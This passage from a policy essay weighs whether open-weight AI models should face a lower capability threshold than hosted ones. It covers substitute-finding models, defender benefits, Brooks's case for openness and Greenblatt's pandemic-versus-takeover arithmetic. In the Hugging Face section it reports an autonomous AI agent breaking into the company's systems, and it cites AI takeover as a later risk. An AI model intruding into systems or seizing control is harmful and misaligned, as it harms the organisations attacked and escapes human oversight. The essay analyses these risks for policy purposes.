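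Commey's third result is a tipping point in a simplified version of the model. Let θ be the net loss from publishing if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, as a share of all the harm they would do with the model. Publishing becomes better than hosting when attackers find substitutes at a rate above

ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

When θ is 0.6, the rate is 0.525 a year, so publishing is better if attackers would need less than about 1.9 years on average. When θ is 1 or more, hosting is better however quickly they find one. More productive defenders usually lower the tipping point because they make better use of a public model.

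Even if a state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights may still be worthwhile because it can limit opportunistic misuse, though it can't take away the state's capability. With Commey's baseline values, publishing with trained safeguards adds 0.26 units a year in wider benefits and 0.21 in harm from extra opportunistic misuse. The loss from being unable to recall the weights is equivalent to another 0.13 units of harm a year. Publishing is then better only if defenders use the model to prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year.

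When Commey varied thirteen of his assumptions together, keeping the model hosted was best in 25.3% of the cases where attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. Across all cases, that share was 7.7% when he used narrow ranges for the assumptions and 32.3% when he used wide ones. AISI's lag of four to seven months doesn't show how long attackers take to find a substitute, because a particular group may not be able to use a model as soon as it is released.

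Commey assumes that the groups search independently, which also leaves out the case most favourable to the marginal-risk argument, where another company publishes a comparable model and everyone gets a substitute on the same day. A second release then adds almost nothing to what either attackers or defenders can do. A developer that still expects large benefits must think its model is better in some other way, perhaps cheaper, easier to adapt or able to run on less hardware. It would have to show that attackers gain little from the same improvements.

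## Do the benefits of open weights justify the same threshold?

When nobody can download a comparable model, a new open release adds risk but may also add benefits. People who favour a single threshold can accept that open release is riskier than hosting and argue that its benefits justify the extra risk.

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies set out those benefits in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 235 signatories included NVIDIA, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition, help defenders and give customers control of their own data. NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, shared the letter and wrote, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (quoted in The State of AI).

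Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that he agreed about access, competition and customer control, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips that run open models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

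### Which benefits need the most capable model?

A lower threshold for open release still lets developers publish weaker models, which bring many of the same benefits. Society loses only the additional benefits that the withheld model would have brought.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with the 100-point scale has a model that scores 70. If users can strip out its refusals, the model would cause 64 units of harm a year as a download and 8 as a hosted service, so publishing it adds 56. Suppose also that open weights would give society 100 units of benefit a year, but people could get 90 of those from a published model that scores 50. Publishing the stronger model then adds 10 units of benefit and 56 of harm. A developer who compared the added harm with the full 100 units of benefit would wrongly decide to publish it.

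Some benefits may also be available through vetted access or another arrangement short of publication.

| Benefit | Does it need the most capable model? | Could people get it without a public download? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Some of it | Largely, if companies give researchers deep access |
| Outside inspection | Yes, to inspect that model | Yes, but only for inspectors the company or a regulator approves |
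| Local use by defenders | Seldom, on the evidence so far | Partly |
| Privacy | Only for the hardest tasks | Rarely |
| Competition | Only for work older models can't do | No |
| Less concentration of power | For equality, yes; for independence, no | No |

### Research and inspection

Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open-weight models for some of its work. But Toh and Jain place safety research in their middle tier, below the frontier. When Greenblatt wrote about open weights in 2025, one reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models and preferred models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. Others in the discussion expected researchers to move to larger models as the tools improved.

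Some problems, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, may appear only in the strongest models. Few universities could study these problems on their own machines even if they had the weights. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guesses that a model of that size would need around 100 data-centre GPUs, costing about $10,000 a day.

Inspection supports an equal threshold more directly, because nobody can check a company's claims about its newest model by examining an older one. The open letter warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A few auditors with full access to the weights could find many of these failures, but the public would have to trust whoever chose the auditors. Publishing the weights lets anyone look, including critics the company would not have invited. However, if they find a dangerous flaw, the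 developer can't fix the copies already in use.

### Defenders and privacy

The best-documented case of open weights helping a defender is from the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff tried to analyse the log with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. This analysis sent no attack data or stolen credentials outside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that the attack came from OpenAI models, including an unreleased one.

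Hugging Face benefited greatly from open weights, but it didn't need the most capable model. AISI found that the model it used, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was useful because it answered the questions and ran locally. A hosted model might also have answered them under vetted access, since Anthropic's programme for defenders covers incident response, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to the provider. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing a model they can run themselves.

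The signatories argue that defenders need "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. Several security specialists think older models are enough for most companies. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle used a mixture of models to find six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the Curl software library, while Claude Mythos Preview found one. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's founder, Fort, reports that small open models could also explain much of what Mythos Preview had found when shown the relevant code. Aisle sells this kind of service, so it gains if customers believe they don't need a frontier model.

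R Street Institute's *Model Panic* uses results like Aisle's to argue that restricting Mythos Preview contained one model but not the ability. The same results weaken the case for publishing a stronger model, because defenders can already do much of their work without it. Fort thinks Mythos-class models are furthest ahead at building complex attacks, which defenders need to do less often than finding and repairing flaws. If he is right, publishing such a model would help attackers more than defenders. A frontier model can still be valuable for defence. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview, but it did so through early access, without public weights.

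Amodei expects attackers to have a larger advantage in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Privacy gives many organisations a reason to run a model themselves, but they don't always need the most capable model. A clinic that wants to summarise patient records can use an older model if it summarises them accurately. A newer open-weight model would help the clinic only with tasks that are too hard for the older model and too sensitive to send to a hosted one.

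### Competition and power

Much of the competitive benefit comes from cheap models. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes how Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. The open letter's signatories themselves recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. A lower threshold for open release would protect companies that sell hosted models from competition mainly on those frontier problems, where they can charge the most.

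The argument about power depends on whether people want independence or equality. In 2026, the US government and Anthropic restricted what others could do with frontier models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* says these restrictions drove businesses and countries to look for AI that "no one else can terminate". An older model on their own computers gives them that independence.

It doesn't make them equal to a company with a much stronger model. If the newest models give their owners a decisive advantage in business, politics or war, only frontier weights would let others keep up. Interconnects also objects to relying on one private company to judge the security of infrastructure the whole world uses. This is the best reason to want the most capable weights published, but publication spreads power unevenly, because people with the most computing power can do the most with a published model.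 They include the authoritarian governments that Amodei fears most.

Hedlin adds a diplomatic benefit that also depends on frontier open-weight models. If the United States proposed safety rules for open-weight models but had none capable enough to be covered, China might see the proposal as an attack on its industry. If both countries published such models, their commitments would be easier to compare.

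A fixed threshold for open release could sacrifice more of the benefits of open models over time. Today's open models are useful partly because they are only months behind hosted ones. If hosted safeguards keep improving and those built into open models don't, developers could host much stronger models than they could release openly, and open models might fall years behind. Interconnects, which supports open models, calls the present delay of six to 18 months a "total blessing" because it gives people time to study new abilities. Far fewer supporters of open models would welcome a delay that kept growing.

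### The case for openness at the frontier

Ben Brooks is a fellow at Harvard who previously led public policy at Stability AI, a developer of open models. In an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, he accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that this doesn't justify any lasting gap between open models and the frontier.

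He begins with safeguards that other people operate. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers. These defences reduce the harm from both published and hosted models, so they may raise both thresholds without bringing them closer together. If DNA screening halved the harm from every model, the hypothetical developer could both host and publish models 10 points more capable than before.

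Brooks then argues that precautionary rules treat open developers unfairly. A company that hosts its model can more easily comply with licensing, export controls and liability for misuse, because it controls who uses the model. A company that publishes its weights could face uncertain liability for what strangers do with them, with no clear way to comply. This is a good argument for clear liability rules, but it doesn't show that the capability thresholds should be equal, since the control that makes compliance easier also prevents some of the harm.

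He mainly argues that restrictions need confident evidence. He thinks regulators should consider how sure they are of a risk, as well as how likely and severe it is. In 2025 he pointed to wide disagreement among experts and wrote that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That description no longer fits cyberattacks. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and Anthropic has reported lone operators running campaigns that used to require a skilled team. The evidence on biological weapons is still much less direct.

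Waiting for strong evidence is also riskier when a developer can't reverse its decision. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the dangers of an open model may become clear only after a major misuse, which could turn the public against open models altogether. Developers can't recall released weights, which weakens Brooks's comparison of restrictions on AI to restrictions on groceries, electricity and the web. Shops can recall contaminated food, and an electricity company can cut off a dangerous connection.

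Finally, Brooks calls the result of too much caution "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential AI from a few companies. They couldn't inspect it properly, adapt it freely or be sure that it kept their data private. As evidence of demand, he cites more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. People made all of these from models that were already public, most of them less capable than the best closed models. These counts are evidence that open weights are useful, but they don't measure how much more useful frontier weights would be.

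Brooks would permit open release by default and restrict it only when the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures can't reduce it. He would accept requiring frontier developers to get outside tests before release, share the results with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. This rule could still produce different thresholds for open release and hosting. If tests gave strong evidence that a model was too dangerous to publish, its developer might still be able to host it with filters, which Brooks agrees lower risk. He disagrees with supporters of a lower threshold mainly about who should have to prove what before the weights are released.

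### How Greenblatt reaches 100,000 deaths

Greenblatt makes a different argument for publishing dangerous models, one that starts by assuming they would kill many people. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, he estimates that publishing models that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year. This figure is an average over many possible outcomes, and in most of them nobody causes a pandemic.

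Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, and estimates that the open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 points. He doesn't show how he gets from one figure to the other, though he mentions that some pandemics could be far deadlier than others and that one attack could inspire more. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many people would both want to attempt such an attack and have some competence.

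Greenblatt then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that cost, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than hosting the same model would, and he doubts that it could. On his estimates, the economic benefits that most of the open letter discusses would not justify publishing these models.

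#### Why he still thinks publication may be worthwhile

Greenblatt thinks open weights may save more lives later, because outside researchers could freely examine and retrain the models, which may help prevent an AI takeover. The public would also see what AI can do and might take the danger more seriously. He estimates that the expected share of people killed by takeover and other causes is perhaps 20%.

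Twenty percent of the 8.2 billion people alive is 1.64 billion expected deaths. If a year of open release reduced that number by one part in 16,400, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. The table shows the break-even reduction under other assumptions and counts a later death the same as an earlier one.

| Expected share of people killed by later AI risks | Deaths added by a year of open release | Reduction in later deaths needed to break even |
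|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100,000 | 1 in 16,400 |
| 20% | 1 million | 1 in 1,640 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 820 |
| 1% | 1 million | 1 in 82 |

If Greenblatt is right about the later danger, even a tenfold error in his estimate of pandemic deaths needn't change the result. Whether open weights make an AI takeover less likely at all matters much more. He acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which he thinks is probably bad. If that effect were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, publication would add deaths from both pandemics and takeover. Nobody can measure a change of one part in 16,400 in the risk of a takeover, so the result depends on a judgement about which effect is larger.

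Other assumptions could also reverse Greenblatt's conclusion. He thinks open weights would add substantially less if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. If he expected governments and companies to handle later risks competently, he wouldn't accept the deaths. He also expects open release to become more clearly harmful once models can speed up research into new biological weapons.

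Developers could also reduce the risk. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the biological risk by a factor of two or three, lowering expected deaths from 100,000 to between 33,000 and 50,000. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. He wants companies that publish such models to filter their training data this way and campaign for better screening.

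### Counting benefits without giving up a risk limit

A developer can count the benefits of open weights and still limit how much harm they can justify. Tse and colleagues keep a fixed red line that a release may not cross. For releases below that line, they recommend weighing the added risk against the added benefit. They write that the benefits alone aren't enough to decide whether a developer should publish a particular model.

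They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk. Bengio and colleagues make that claim only about models not capable enough to be dangerous, and add that it depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The claim therefore offers little support for releasing the weights of a model that a developer could host only behind strong safeguards.

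The hypothetical developer could apply this approach by publishing any model that would cause at most 16 units of harm a year and none that would cause more than 32. Between those limits, it would publish a model only if the extra benefits exceeded the extra harm and no safer arrangement would provide those benefits. If users can strip out refusals, the developer can publish any model that scores up to 50 and decide case by case on those that score between 50 and 60. Its threshold for hosted deployment is still 80, so benefits can narrow the gap between the two thresholds from 30 points to 20.

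To close the gap through benefits alone, the developer would have to accept 128 units of harm from a published model, eight times as much as it accepts from a hosted one. It would also have to ignore the benefits of hosting. If those benefits justified accepting 32 units of harm from a hosted model, the hosted threshold would rise to 90 and the gap would return to 30 points.

### Why people who agree on the facts still disagree

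People who accept every estimate in Greenblatt's post could still disagree about when to act. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals will use open models for serious hacking, but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. The author expects governments to act quickly after the first serious incident, long before hackers could bring down the internet. He thinks AI will probably make biological attacks slightly more deadly before it makes them vastly more deadly, which would also give a warning. He admits that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack before a large one.

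Someone else could accept those predictions and still want a lower threshold for open release today, because a ban after the first incident would stop the next release, but criminals would keep every model that developers had already published. How much this matters to people depends partly on whether they fear an irreversible mistake more than restrictions that governments and companies might never lift.

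People also disagree about who may take a risk on behalf of others. A pandemic would kill many people who had never used the model and had no say in its release. Someone who compares only the totals might accept those deaths for a larger reduction in later ones, but others might think no company has the right to make that decision. Greenblatt thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but says a company that published such a model on its own would be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action". He would want an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, to decide.
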